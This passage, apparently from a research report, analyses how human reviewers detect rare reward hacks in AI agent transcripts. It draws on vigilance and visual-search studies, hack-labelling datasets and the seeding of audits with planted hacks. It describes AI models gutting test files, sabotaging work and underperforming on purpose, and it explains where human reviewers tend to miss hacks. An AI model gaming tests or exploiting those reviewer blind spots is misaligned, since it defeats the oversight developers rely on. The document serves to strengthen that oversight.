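Much of this evidence is about people who delegate work to AI, such as writing an essay, and so get less practice at it. Reviewers who read hundreds of transcripts may instead get better at reading them. The argument applies more directly to reviewers who depend on AI-written summaries and seldom examine the underlying commands. Even for people who delegate, the evidence is mixed. Dissanayake and colleagues found no association between experience with AI agents and success at fixing silent defects, although a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate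 one.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise as they happen. This reply is reasonable for live supervision but weaker for an audit, because the transcript is already complete and the reviewer can reread it.

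The proposed decline also differs from the vigilance decrement, which develops over minutes or hours. If reviewers lose skill over months, a 20-minute break won't restore it. A developer could look for such a loss by testing the same reviewers on transcripts with known answers at intervals over a year, and comparing their accuracy with that of a group that does less reviewing.

### How researchers found and labelled known hacks

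Several research groups have had people check labels on transcripts that may contain reward hacks. The groups wanted accurate labels for testing automated monitors, so they put together samples with plenty of hacks. Their results therefore don't show that people reliably detect rare hacks.

METR gathered the examples for its MALT collection in two ways. Its staff searched existing runs for anomalous scores and words such as "cheating" and "exploit", with some help from an automated classifier. People then reviewed each reward-hacking run before including it. METR also instructed models to misbehave, mostly by sabotaging their work or deliberately underperforming. Of the 2,690 runs that people reviewed, 1,676 showed a behaviour of interest and 1,014 were benign. Only 103 runs contained unprompted reward hacking.

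The 62% share of reviewed runs with a positive label therefore mostly reflects what METR searched for or created, so METR doesn't treat its frequencies as base rates. The search also favoured hacks that are easy to notice, such as those that produce impossibly high scores. A hack that earns an ordinary pass and contains no suspicious words could remain among the runs that METR presumed benign.

METR estimates that 6% of the 8,229 presumed benign runs that nobody reviewed by hand have the wrong label, or about 490 runs. That is almost three times the 171 unprompted runs in which METR found a behaviour of interest. The errors could involve any of the behaviours METR was looking for, including giving up early, so the number of missed hacks is unknown. Still, a 6% label error rate would be 12 times a real hack rate of 0.5%.

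*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* describes TRACE, a benchmark built from transcripts that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote on request. Automated validators checked whether each transcript was realistic and whether its hack was detectable, and the results determined which transcripts went to three engineers for review. The engineers accepted about 81%. Removing the rejected transcripts left 517, of which 268 contained a hack.

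This procedure makes the labels more trustworthy, but it probably also removes some of the hardest cases. A hack subtle enough to get past both the validators and the engineers is unlikely to be in the benchmark with the right label. The engineers' performance on the finished benchmark is also a poor measure of human accuracy, because the labels depend partly on their own judgements.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, used an AI judge and a set of rules to label 173,561 coding attempts by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They used prompts that encouraged shortcuts, because under a neutral prompt only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts contained one. To check the labels, one person labelled 305 attempts without seeing the judge's verdicts, using a language model to help interpret the code, and agreed with the final labels on 97% of them.

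The sample was stratified, with a set number of attempts from each category. The judge classified 54% of the sample as shortcuts, compared with about 20% of the full collection. Jiang and colleagues caution that the agreement rates describe the strata rather than the whole collection.

Only 30 of the 305 came from the attempts that the rules had labelled clean without the judge reading them. The annotator confirmed all 30, but zero errors in 30 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%. The AI judge checked a larger random sample of 1,000 attempts that the first screen had skipped, and found 104 shortcuts. Nearly all of these had emptied or gutted the test file without submitting a solution, and a minimum-length filter had excluded them.

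Jiang and colleagues then had the judge read every attempt of that kind. Their sample suggests a shortcut rate of about 0.55% among the 36,661 attempts left unread, or roughly 200 shortcuts. At that rate, a sample of 30 would most likely contain no shortcuts, so it couldn't test whether a person would catch one.

### Why agreement on an enriched sample is not a miss rate

In an enriched sample, researchers have deliberately made targets more common than they are in the real queue, because a random sample could contain too few to study. If one transcript in 200 contained a hack, a random sample as large as TRACE would include only two or three such transcripts.

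Researchers often report agreement between labellers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if each flagged their usual share of items at random. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The TRACE engineers had a κ of 0.78 on whether a transcript contained a hack and 0.82 on the type of hack. Jiang and colleagues' annotator had a κ of 0.94 with the final labels.

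The same reviewers can have a very different κ when hacks are rare. Suppose that two reviewers have the same hit rate, H, and false alarm rate, F, and make their mistakes independently. If p is the prevalence, each flags a share q = pH + (1 − p)F of the transcripts, and

κ = p(1 − p)(H − F)²/[q(1 − q)]

With H at 94% and F at 6%, κ at TRACE's prevalence of 52% is 0.77, close to what the engineers achieved. The table compares this with two possibilities at a prevalence of one in 200. In the first, the reviewers behave as before. In the second, their discriminability stays the same but their criterion rises by 0.8, about as much as it rose in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment when prevalence fell from 50% to 2%.

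| Prevalence | Criterion, c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0 | 94% | 6% | 89% | 0.77 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 94% | 6% | 89% | 0.06 |
| 0.5% | 0.8 | 77% | 0.9% | 98% | 0.23 |

If only the prevalence changes, κ drops from 0.77 to 0.06. The reviewers still catch 47 of the 50 hacks in 10,000 transcripts, but each also raises about 600 false alarms, seldom on the same transcripts as the others. If they become more cautious about flagging transcripts, they miss about 11 hacks instead of 3, yet both measures of agreement improve. A developer who monitored reviewers by their agreement could mistake a rise in misses for better work.

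Real reviewers' mistakes won't be fully independent. Two people who both skim the middle of long transcripts will miss many of the same hacks and agree that those transcripts are clean. High agreement can therefore result from a shared weakness, and a second reviewer for each transcript would recover fewer hacks than the formula implies.

The calculation also leaves out how the hacks were selected. Enriched samples contain hacks that somebody has already found or deliberately produced, while an audit is meant to find hacks that have escaped notice. Reviewers might do worse on these unnoticed hacks even if such hacks were common.

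The TRACE researchers tested AI models as reviewers on groups of up to ten transcripts, varying the share of clean transcripts from 25% to 90%. All the models became better at identifying the type of hack as hacks became rarer. The researchers suggest this was because the models had more normal behaviour to compare the hacks with. People might benefit from the same comparison, but they would also bring the expectations and habits that make them miss rare targets in other tasks, so the models' improvement can't be used to predict how human reviewers would do.

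## Whether seeding known defects helps

An enriched sample can't show how many hacks reviewers miss in the real queue, but a developer can mix items with known answers into that queue. A seeded item might be a transcript that contains a planted hack but looks to the reviewer like any other transcript. A developer might seed the queue to help reviewers detect more real hacks, to measure how many they catch, or to train them on hacks they seldom see. These purposes can conflict, because it takes many seeds to change how people search, and once their search has changed, their hit rate no longer describes how they work without seeds.

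In most experiments, seeding known targets has raised the hit rate for rare ones. It often also leads to more false alarms, and the gain may not extend to kinds of target that weren't seeded.

### Fictional threats at airports

Garvey and colleagues tried the idea in 1959, about a decade after Mackworth's clock experiments, using artificial signals for people on watch. Wilkinson tried it in an inspection task in 1964. A watch-keeper may wait a long time for a real signal and never learn about the ones they missed. An artificial signal gives them something to find, and the experimenter, who knows when it appeared, can tell them whether they caught it.

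The best-known modern version is threat image projection, which inserts a fictional gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes a plan for a US government evaluation of it on an explosives-detection machine. According to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), aviation officials wanted the system to train screeners and record their responses, and hoped that seeing fictional threats throughout a shift would make screeners more diligent.

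*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how airports use the system. A screener who flags a fictional threat learns immediately that it was a test, and one whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training. The paper also cites Catchpole and colleagues, who found that threat detection increased at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that had not. Screeners said the system made the work more engaging. This is encouraging, but airports that adopt a new system may also change their training or staffing.

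Cutler and Paddock suggested in 2009 that the benefit depends on how an airport sets up the system. Becker and colleagues list the settings researchers consider important, including the mix of threat images, how often they appear, and whether screeners get feedback on the types of threat they miss. Outsiders can't easily tell which settings work, because US rules restrict the release of performance data.

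The authorities have also had trouble learning from the data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, examined the records for fiscal years 2009 to 2014. Its report *Aviation Security* (2016) says they were incomplete in every year because of software compatibility problems and because machines couldn't upload results automatically. GAO considered the records too unreliable to publish, and found that the Transportation Security Administration had not looked for national trends in the results it did have.

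### Bursts of common targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tested seeding in the seventh experiment of a 2007 series on simulated baggage screening. Chen and Howe (2016) describe the design in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Participants first practised on 300 bags, half of which contained a target. They then searched 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence without feedback, interspersed with ten bursts of 40 bags at 50% prevalence with feedback. Including the bursts, about 16% of the bags searched after practice contained a target.

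The bursts removed the low-prevalence effect. The share of targets people missed was no larger in the rare-target trials than in the bursts. People also made more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same. The simplest explanation is that people kept using the criterion from the bursts in the trials that followed.

Seeding an audit with known hacks could lead reviewers to miss fewer real hacks but flag more honest transcripts, without making them better at telling the two apart. This would be worthwhile if missing a hack is much worse than having to check a flagged transcript again.

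Bursts sometimes seem to improve discrimination. Evans and colleagues tested them in 2011 with professionals who screen for cervical cancer, and Wolfe and colleagues did so in the 2013 experiment with airport screeners. Both groups of screeners became more willing to report targets, and their d′ also rose. Chen and Howe point out that rarity had lowered d′ in these two tasks but not in the 2007 task, so the bursts had a loss to reverse. In the airport experiment, though, practice could also explain the rise.

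The appearance of the common targets also matters. In another part of the 2007 series, people looking for any tool found a rare tool more often when a different tool appeared frequently. But adding a water bottle as a second target on 44% of trials did not help people find a rare gun, even though it raised the overall prevalence of targets as much as a frequent weapon would have. Giving reviewers more things to find may therefore be useless if those things don't resemble reward hacks.

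### One reader with seeds or two without

Chen and Howe wanted to know whether seeding would be a better use of time than having a second person read every mammogram. They gave students noisy images to search for a faint T or, in a second experiment, a fuzzy disc that stood for a malignant tumour. Targets appeared in 4% of the real images. Under the double-reading protocol, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. Under the seeded protocol, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search seeded images, all of which contained a target. This raised prevalence to 44%, which takes about 71 seeds per 100 real images. Participants knew about the seeds and their purpose, but had to search each image to find out whether it contained a target.

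Participants caught more of the real targets under the seeded protocol. In each experiment, a resampling analysis put the odds that the hit rate had increased at about 9 to 1. In the first experiment, where targets were easier to tell from the background, the odds that d′ had improved were about 3 to 1. In the second, d′ showed no sign of improvement, and false alarms almost tripled, to around 20%. Chen and Howe concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial.

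This conclusion is reasonable for a choice between the two protocols, but it understates what seeds might do for an individual reader. Suppose that everyone says "yes" to a given kind of image with the same probability, a, and makes independent mistakes. The double-reading protocol reports a target if both searchers say "yes", or if one does and the reviewer agrees. The chance of this is

a² + 2a²(1 − a)

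The seeded protocol reports a target if the only searcher says "yes" and at least one of two reviewers agrees. The chance of this is

a[1 − (1 − a)²]

If everyone has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, double reading catches 90% of targets with 2.8% false alarms (d′ = 3.2), while the seeded protocol catches 77% with 1.9% false alarms (d′ = 2.8). In this example, the seeds would have to improve the searcher's own discrimination just for the seeded protocol to match double reading. The seeds may therefore have helped each searcher somewhat even though the protocol didn't beat double reading.

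### Scattered seeds and the hacks they leave out

Seeds can also be scattered through a session instead of grouped in a burst. Becker and colleagues compared the two approaches in the first of four experiments, in which 102 students looked for a T among L-like shapes. All the students completed a control block of 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In another block, they searched 250 real displays plus 50 extra ones with feedback. About half the students saw the extras in a burst halfway through, with a T in 50% of them. For the rest, every extra contained a T and appeared at a random point, which raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%.

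Both methods raised the hit rate on real displays, and the size of the increase did not differ reliably between them. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in all conditions. Correct "absent" answers took 2.99 seconds with the extra displays and 2.76 seconds without them, which suggests a slightly higher quitting threshold.

In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. Each target appeared in 10% of the 150 real displays. The researchers added 50 seeds and varied how many of them contained each target. The table gives the average gain in hit rate divided by how much the gain varied between people.

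| Share of seeds with this target | Target's frequency, counting seeds | Standardised gain in hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

People found more of a target when more of the seeds contained it, but seeding did not improve detection of a target that never appeared among the seeds. The lack of benefit is what one would expect if people respond to how often they meet each particular target, because adding seeds of one kind reduced the other kind from 10% to 7.5% of the stream. The 95% confidence interval for the unseeded target runs from about −0.40 to 0.08, so seeds could have modestly reduced its detection.

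The third experiment used eye tracking to find out why seeds help. Thirty-two students searched displays of 24 letters, and 80% of the seeds contained one target while 20% contained the other. Seeds raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%, mostly because students looked at more of the targets. The share of targets they missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share they looked at but failed to recognise did not change reliably.

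However, the students did not search more of each display. They inspected an average of 16.8 letters on target-free displays with seeds and 16.5 without. Seeding did change where they looked. Over roughly the first twelve fixations, they favoured letters that resembled the more frequently seeded target. This supports the guidance account, in which people look first for what they expect to find.

In the eye-tracking experiment, detection improved for both the more and the less frequently seeded targets, and the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant. The results therefore don't prove that seeds help only with the targets they contain most often. Seeds may also make people search more thoroughly in other conditions, since participants took longer to answer "absent" in the other three experiments.

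In the fourth experiment, 81 students did a similar task with 12-letter displays. About half received feedback on the seeds, and for the rest, nothing distinguished seeds from other displays. Across both groups, the hit rate rose from 68.7% without seeds to 74.4% with them. For the frequently seeded target, it rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Feedback did not significantly change the improvement, so people seem to benefit mainly from encountering more targets.

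Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because the group that received it had a higher overall hit rate, 75.1% against 68.0%. That comparison includes the control block, in which nobody received feedback, so the group may simply have been better at the task. A better argument is that people can't learn from a seed they miss. Participants without feedback missed about 30% of the seeds, so they noticed fewer targets than the experimenters had planned.

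Becker and colleagues suggest that seeds improved discriminability, since hits rose without a measurable rise in false alarms. But false alarms were so rare that a change in criterion could have gone undetected. If the false alarm rate were 1%, a criterion shift large enough to raise hits from 68.0% to 75.6% would raise false alarms to only 1.8%, or about one more per person in a block with 120 target-free displays. The eye-tracking data are better evidence that something other than the criterion changed, because a greater readiness to say "yes" wouldn't by itself direct people's eyes to the target.

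### Gold items in a labelling contest

Data-labelling companies often mix in gold-standard items, whose answers they already know, to check their workers. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, used this practice to test seeding on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether each white blood cell they saw was a blast, a cancerous cell. One-third of the images were gold items with feedback, and the platform treated the other two-thirds as unlabelled.

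Blasts made up 20% of the supposedly unlabelled images in all conditions. The researchers set the share of blasts among the gold items at 20% or 50%, so blasts made up 20% or 30% of everything a participant saw. Some participants answered yes or no, while others gave a probability.

With gold items at 20% blasts, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the other cells. Balancing the gold items, so that half were blasts, reduced misses and increased false alarms, bringing the two error rates much closer. The prizes may have contributed to this shift, because participants' scores depended only on the gold items. A reviewer whose pay or standing depends on seeded items would have a similar reason to adopt whatever criterion scores best on them.

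#### Recalibrating probabilities

Epping and colleagues combined nine people's answers for each image. Averaging probabilities can preserve evidence that a majority vote discards. If four people give a 90% chance of a blast and five give 40%, the majority vote is "no", but the average is 62%. When gold items were at 20%, yes-or-no votes missed 28% of blasts, and averaged probabilities missed far fewer.

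The researchers then used the gold items to correct the probabilities. If p is the original probability and f(p) the corrected one, their formula is

ln[f(p)/(1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

The term ln[p/(1 − p)] is the log-odds of p. A larger α pushes answers further from 50%, and a larger β pushes all of them towards "yes". The researchers chose α and β to fit the known answers, first for each participant and then for the crowd's combined answers.

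Correcting only the individual answers increased misses. In the condition with gold items at 20%, individual misses rose to about 60%, while false alarms fell to about 3%. A well-calibrated person may seldom give a rare target a probability above 50%, much as the ideal observer with equal stakes seldom flags one. The average of these corrected answers was also too low. In one example, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts.

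Correcting the crowd's average addressed this, reducing misses to around 9% while false alarms were still only about 3%. With α at 2 and β at 2.25, for instance, the correction raises an average of 36% to 75% but leaves an average of 10% almost unchanged.

The improvement carried over to image classifiers that the researchers trained on the crowd's labels and tested against the true answers. When blasts made up 20% of the gold items, the classifier trained on yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, compared with 28% for the labels themselves. Classifiers trained on the fully corrected labels missed the fewest in that condition. Balanced gold items also reduced the classifiers' misses but somewhat increased their false alarms. Biased audits could similarly weaken an automated monitor if a developer trains it on reviewers' verdicts.

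Applying the correction to an audit would be harder. Nine reviews of every transcript would be expensive, and 20% is a high prevalence for an audit. The seeds would probably also contain a much larger share of hacks than the real queue does, so probabilities fitted to the seeds would be too high for real transcripts. If seeds and real items are otherwise alike, one can adjust for this by adding

ln[p_real/(1 − p_real)] − ln[p_seed/(1 − p_seed)]

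to the corrected log-odds, where p_real and p_seed are the two prevalences. Suppose half the seeds but only 0.5% of real transcripts contain a hack. A corrected probability of 90% would then drop to about 4%. The adjustment requires an estimate of the real hack rate, which the audit may have been meant to provide. A developer could still use the unadjusted scores to decide which transcripts deserve a second look.

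### Why feedback can help or hurt

Caruso and colleagues found that feedback on every item is associated with a larger shift towards caution, yet most of the successful seeding schemes include feedback. The results probably differ because feedback on every item in a low-prevalence queue mostly reveals false alarms, while feedback only on seeds, where targets are common, draws attention to misses.

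Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, tested whether the effects of prevalence and feedback carry over between blocks. The 803 participants used DiagnosUs to judge whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. Each block had 80 images, of which either 20% or 50% showed melanomas, and gave feedback on every image or on none. After a block with feedback, people were more willing to report melanomas in the next block if the earlier one had 50% melanomas, and less willing if it had 20%. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block, and d′ hardly changed in any condition.

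Matching the defect rate in the gold items to the real prevalence may therefore be a mistake if reviewers receive feedback on them, because it could teach reviewers to be cautious about flagging defects. Wolfe infers that a prevalence somewhere between 20% and 50% would leave the criterion unchanged for these images. The neutral point could be different for transcripts.

It is unclear how long the effect lasts. Chen and Howe cite research in which the effect of a high-prevalence block faded over a few dozen trials, so they kept adding seeds throughout. In Wolfe's data, the shift was as large in the second half of the next block as in the first, and it persisted when more than two hours separated the blocks. Wolfe doesn't know whether one block of 80 images would affect a whole day's work.

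Becker and colleagues' fourth experiment found that seeds helped without feedback, which seems to conflict with Wolfe's finding that blocks without feedback had no lasting effect. One difference is that Becker and colleagues measured detection while seeds were still appearing. Another is that a T is usually obvious once a person looks at it, so finding one confirms that targets are common, whereas a person who sees an ambiguous mole may never know whether it was a melanoma. By the same reasoning, seeds with blatant hacks might work without feedback, while seeds with subtle ones would need an explanation afterwards.

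Feedback on seeds could also correct an imbalance in ordinary audits, where reviewers may hear about their false alarms but seldom about their misses.

### Seeds as a measurement

Seeding an audit with known hacks lets its organizers measure how many of them a reviewer finds. This hit rate is a fair estimate of the hit rate on real hacks only if the seeds are about as hard to find and the reviewer treats them the same way.

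Airport researchers have found that individual screeners are difficult to score. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large, representative library of threats and pooling each screener's results until there are enough for statistical analysis. It also recommends adjusting for how difficult the item is to recognize, the angle of view, how much other objects overlap it and how complex the bag is. The equivalents in a transcript might be the type of hack, its position, how much it looks like a routine edit and the length of the run. Without such adjustments, a reviewer who is given obvious seeds will look better than one who is given subtle ones.

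Epping and colleagues recommend keeping measurement separate from feedback. The measurement set should have the same prevalence as the real queue, while the feedback set can have whatever prevalence best counteracts people's biases. The mammography experiment by Evans and colleagues is close to a pure measurement, because the inserted cases left cancer rare and came without special feedback, so the radiologists had little reason to change how they worked. Data collection took nine months, and the resulting estimate was still imprecise. An audit needs more seeds if its estimate must be more precise.

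If a developer also uses many seeds with feedback to raise detection, the measured hit rate applies only while those seeds continue. Removing them could lower detection, and the developer would no longer have a hit rate that could show the drop.

The false alarm rate can usually be measured from the real transcripts in the queue, but not from seeds that contain hacks. When only 0.1% of real transcripts contain a hack, almost all are clean, so the false alarm rate is close to the number of flags that turn out to be wrong divided by the number of real transcripts reviewed.

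### Costs and risks in an audit

#### Time

Reviewing seeds leaves less time for real transcripts. The experiments used many seeds, and seeding raised the hit rate on real items in every experiment.

| Experiment | Added items per 100 real ones | Prevalence without and with them | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, 2007 | 40 | 2%, 16% | Increased |
| Chen and Howe | 71 | 4%, 44% | Nearly tripled in the second experiment |
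| Becker and colleagues, scattered seeds in the first experiment | 20 | 10%, 25% | No clear change |
| Becker and colleagues, other experiments | 33 | 20%, 40% | No clear change |
| Epping and colleagues, balanced gold items | 50 | 20%, 30% | Increased |

Airport screeners have to inspect every bag, so seeding is worthwhile there if the better detection justifies the delay. An audit usually samples from far more transcripts than anyone could read, so each seed a reviewer reads takes the place of a real transcript. If a developer adds s seeds per real transcript, reviewers with a fixed number of hours read 1/(1 + s) times as many real transcripts as they would without seeds. They find more real hacks only if seeding multiplies their hit rate by more than 1 + s.

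The seeds in Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment would fail this test. They added a third more displays but multiplied the hit rate by only 1.11. If every display took the same time, students would have found about 20% more real targets by searching additional real displays instead of the seeds. The case for seeding could be better in an audit, where rarity may reduce the hit rate much further and leave seeds more room to raise it. At a prevalence of 0.1%, adding about 11 seeds per 100 real transcripts would bring the combined prevalence to 10%. Seeding would then break even if it raised reviewers' hit rate from 30% to just over 33%.

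#### Recognisable seeds

Reviewers who can tell that a hack was planted will catch it without getting any better at catching real ones, and their measured hit rate will be too high. This is a serious risk for transcripts that a model wrote on request, which may have a recognisable style or an unusually tidy story. Inserting a hack into a real transcript could preserve the style but leave inconsistencies, such as a file that changes when no command changed it.

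Reviewers can know that some transcripts are seeded, as long as they can't tell which ones before judging them. Chen and Howe's participants knew about the seeds and still found more real targets. A developer could check whether seeds are recognizable by asking reviewers to guess which transcripts are seeded. The developer could also add edited transcripts without hacks, so that signs of editing don't reveal which transcripts contain planted hacks.

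A reviewer might also dismiss a real hack as a test. Airports avoid this confusion by revealing a fictional threat as soon as the screener flags it. An audit could do the same and treat every other flag as potentially real.

#### Hacks that nobody seeded

Reviewers are partly looking for hacks that nobody has thought of, and nobody can seed those. The result for the unseeded letter in Becker and colleagues' second experiment is therefore worrying. If a queue were full of seeded test-skipping, developers could measure an excellent hit rate while reviewers kept missing a new hack.

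The experiment with letters may overstate the problem, because Becker and colleagues chose a T and an O specifically because they have no features in common. Reward hacks often share a more abstract property, such as an action that affects the score without advancing the task. People can use categories to guide a search, so a varied set of seeds might help auditors find other hacks with that property. Becker and colleagues consider this possible but untested. The 2007 experiment with bursts offers some support, since the inserted guns and knives were different examples from the real targets, although they probably looked similar.

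Another approach is to teach people what safe items look like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* reports four experiments that trained novices to recognise 14 categories of permitted objects. They could then search simulated baggage effectively without having learned a set of targets. A reviewer who knows what honest work on a task looks like might similarly notice an unfamiliar hack. The analogy is weaker for code, where a hack can consist entirely of ordinary commands.

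#### Seeds in the training data

If a planted hack gets back into the training data with the high score it appeared to earn, training could reinforce the behaviour that the audit is supposed to remove. Even if the model never trains on it, counting it as a real finding will inflate the recorded hack rate, and a monitor trained on it may learn to recognise signs of planting instead of signs of hacking.

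Epping and colleagues trained their classifiers only on images outside the gold set, so their results don't show how much harm seeds left in the training data would do. An audit can do the same by giving each seed a permanent label hidden from reviewers and excluding the labelled items before anyone trains a model or calculates a hack rate.

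## Other ways to raise the detection of rare targets

Seeding takes up reviewing time and may do little for kinds of hack that nobody has seeded, so developers have good reason to consider alternatives. Attempts to make one person search more carefully have mostly failed to remove the effect of rarity. Adding a second person or changing the question that people answer has worked better, but the results depend heavily on how it is done.

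### Slower searches, split displays and cameras

Wolfe and colleagues' penalties for fast answers left misses fairly high, although forcing people to take longer should help if they miss rare targets because they stop too soon. According to Chen and Howe's summary of the research, an enforced delay can prevent hasty key presses in an easy search, but longer search times do not reduce misses in a difficult one. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, split the display in two so that people had fewer items to search at a time, but the low-prevalence effect persisted.

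Two other teams used an eye tracker to show people, as they searched, which parts of the display they had not looked at. According to Becker and colleagues, this did not make the searches more thorough or reduce the effect of rarity. Perhaps people who expect to find nothing see little reason to go back, even when they know what they have skipped. Software that lists the files a reviewer hasn't opened might fail for the same reason. A developer could require reviewers to open every file, but the experiments with delays suggest that reviewers won't always search a file better when they spend more time on it.

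People miss slightly fewer targets when they are being watched. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, had students look for tools among other objects, once alone and once in front of two video cameras. The students believed that a stranger would later analyse the footage. At 2% prevalence, they missed 30.7% of the targets on camera and 33.4% off camera. At 50% prevalence, they missed 6.0% and 6.3%. The overall reduction was only just statistically significant, and the cameras did not reliably change how much rarity increased misses.

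Some people search longer without being told to, and this seems to make them less likely to miss rare targets. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), cite a finding that rarity affects older adults less because they search for longer before giving up. Peltier and Becker, in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), concluded that differences between students could predict who finds rare targets. Choosing reviewers carefully may therefore improve detection more than slowing down whoever is available.

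### Rewards, warnings and pledges

When targets are rare, an ideal observer requires stronger evidence before reporting one. Rewarding people for finding rare targets should, in theory, offset this caution. Rarity makes real people less cautious than it would make an ideal observer, so a modest reward might be enough.

The evidence on rewards is mixed. Navalpakkam and colleagues found that larger rewards for correct detections could restore the detection of rare targets, but two later studies contradicted this. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* tested rewards in a harder task, where people looked for three possible targets under a time limit and earned points towards a £25 lottery. When rarer targets earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than a group for whom all targets earned the same, although rarity still had a stronger influence than reward.

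A developer could similarly pay more for confirmed hacks of unusual kinds. But if false alarms carry no penalty, the best way to earn the bonus is to flag everything. Penalizing misses would be practical only for seeded hacks.

Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota tried to motivate people by means other than money. In each of their five experiments, people with no medical training searched 500 displays, 20 of which contained a target. The table compares each group with a control group.

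| What the participants were told or asked to do | Task | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told they were missing about 40% of cancers, when most people miss 20% | Mammograms | Fell | Rose |
| Told the same, and also that they raised too many false alarms | Mammograms | No reliable change | Rose |
| Signed a pledge to search as well as they could | Letters | Fell | No reliable change |
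| Signed the same pledge | Mammograms | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Read a passage about the dangers of wrong diagnoses | Mammograms | Fell | No reliable change |

The feedback used invented error rates. Telling people that they were missing too many cancers made them more willing to report one and slower to decide that there was none, but no better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Telling another group that they were doing better than average had no effect. The pledge may have failed with mammograms because people already thought the task was important, but the passage about wrong diagnoses then reduced misses in the same task, so evidently they could still be motivated further.

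Every group searched at 4% prevalence, so the experiments show that some messages reduce misses of rare targets, but not that they reduce the effect of rarity. The same messages might help just as much with common targets, and Miyazaki's cameras did help roughly equally with both. The distinction matters less to a developer, who wants fewer misses whatever the reason. With only 20 people in each group, though, the size of any benefit is uncertain.

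Explaining to reviewers why a missed hack matters takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even on this evidence. False feedback is a poor idea, because reviewers who discovered the deception would have reason to distrust all later feedback. A developer who uses seeded items can tell reviewers their real miss rate instead.

### A second reader

In an early test of double reading in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues had pairs of people search the same X-rayed bags, and misses fell only slightly. Chen and Howe describe double reading as a particularly poor remedy because when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

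In *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search* (2021), Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips had volunteers search 1,000 mammograms at 2% prevalence and 80 at 50%, and let them correct their own slips. Some pairs worked in separate rooms and scored a hit if either member flagged the target. These pairs missed nothing at either prevalence. Other pairs shared a screen and had to agree on an answer. They also missed fewer targets than people working alone, and the rarity of targets no longer significantly affected their performance.

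The perfect score came from only 12 pairs, who were looking for a single kind of mass that was easy to recognise once they looked at it. A second experiment used a range of masses and still found a substantial benefit. It made no difference whether both people read the images in the same order, although the session lasted about two hours.

A second look recovers more targets when people miss them by chance than when they miss them because of something about the target. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) tested this by showing people every display twice. In one condition, people missed 41% of the targets the first time and 36% the second time. If the misses had been independent, people would have missed 0.41 × 0.36 = 15% of the targets both times. They missed 20% both times, so the second look recovered about half of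 the targets missed on the first. Across the experiments, an estimated 70% to 90% of misses were random.

That estimate is probably too optimistic for an audit, because half of the displays contained a target and the target was always obvious once found. In an earlier experiment that Wolfe and colleagues describe, people were more likely to miss faint targets both times. Subtle hacks may resemble faint targets more closely than obvious ones.

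Second readings also take time that reviewers could spend on unread transcripts. If each reviewer catches a share h of hacks and their misses are independent, a second reviewer finds a further h(1 − h) of the hacks in a batch, but would find h of the hacks in a new batch of the same size. If h is 50%, the new batch yields twice as many hacks. Double reading therefore makes most sense when every transcript in a set matters, such as when a monitor has flagged them.

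It has another use, which is to estimate how many hacks both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds a confirmed hacks, the other finds b, and m of these are the same. The share of the first reviewer's hacks that the second also found, m/a, estimates the second reviewer's hit rate, so the total number of hacks is about

a × b/m

Ecologists use the same method to count animals. If some hacks are hard for every reviewer to find, the estimate will be too low, by about 12% with the miss rates from the condition just described. The method also needs enough hacks for the overlap to be informative, which is a serious limitation at a prevalence of 0.1%.

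Two people can also divide the work by type of target. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites an experiment by Menneer and colleagues in which people who divided the targets between them missed fewer rare ones than people who searched for every type. In an audit, one reviewer could look for tampered tests and another for fabricated results. Somebody would still have to look for other kinds of hack.

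### Why majority votes can make matters worse

Data-labelling companies often have several people label each item and take the majority answer. When targets are rare, taking the majority answer can increase misses. Epping and colleagues showed this by reanalysing older data in which students judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. The students knew how common cancerous cells were in each block and received no feedback in the main part of the experiment. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed an average of 51.1% of them.

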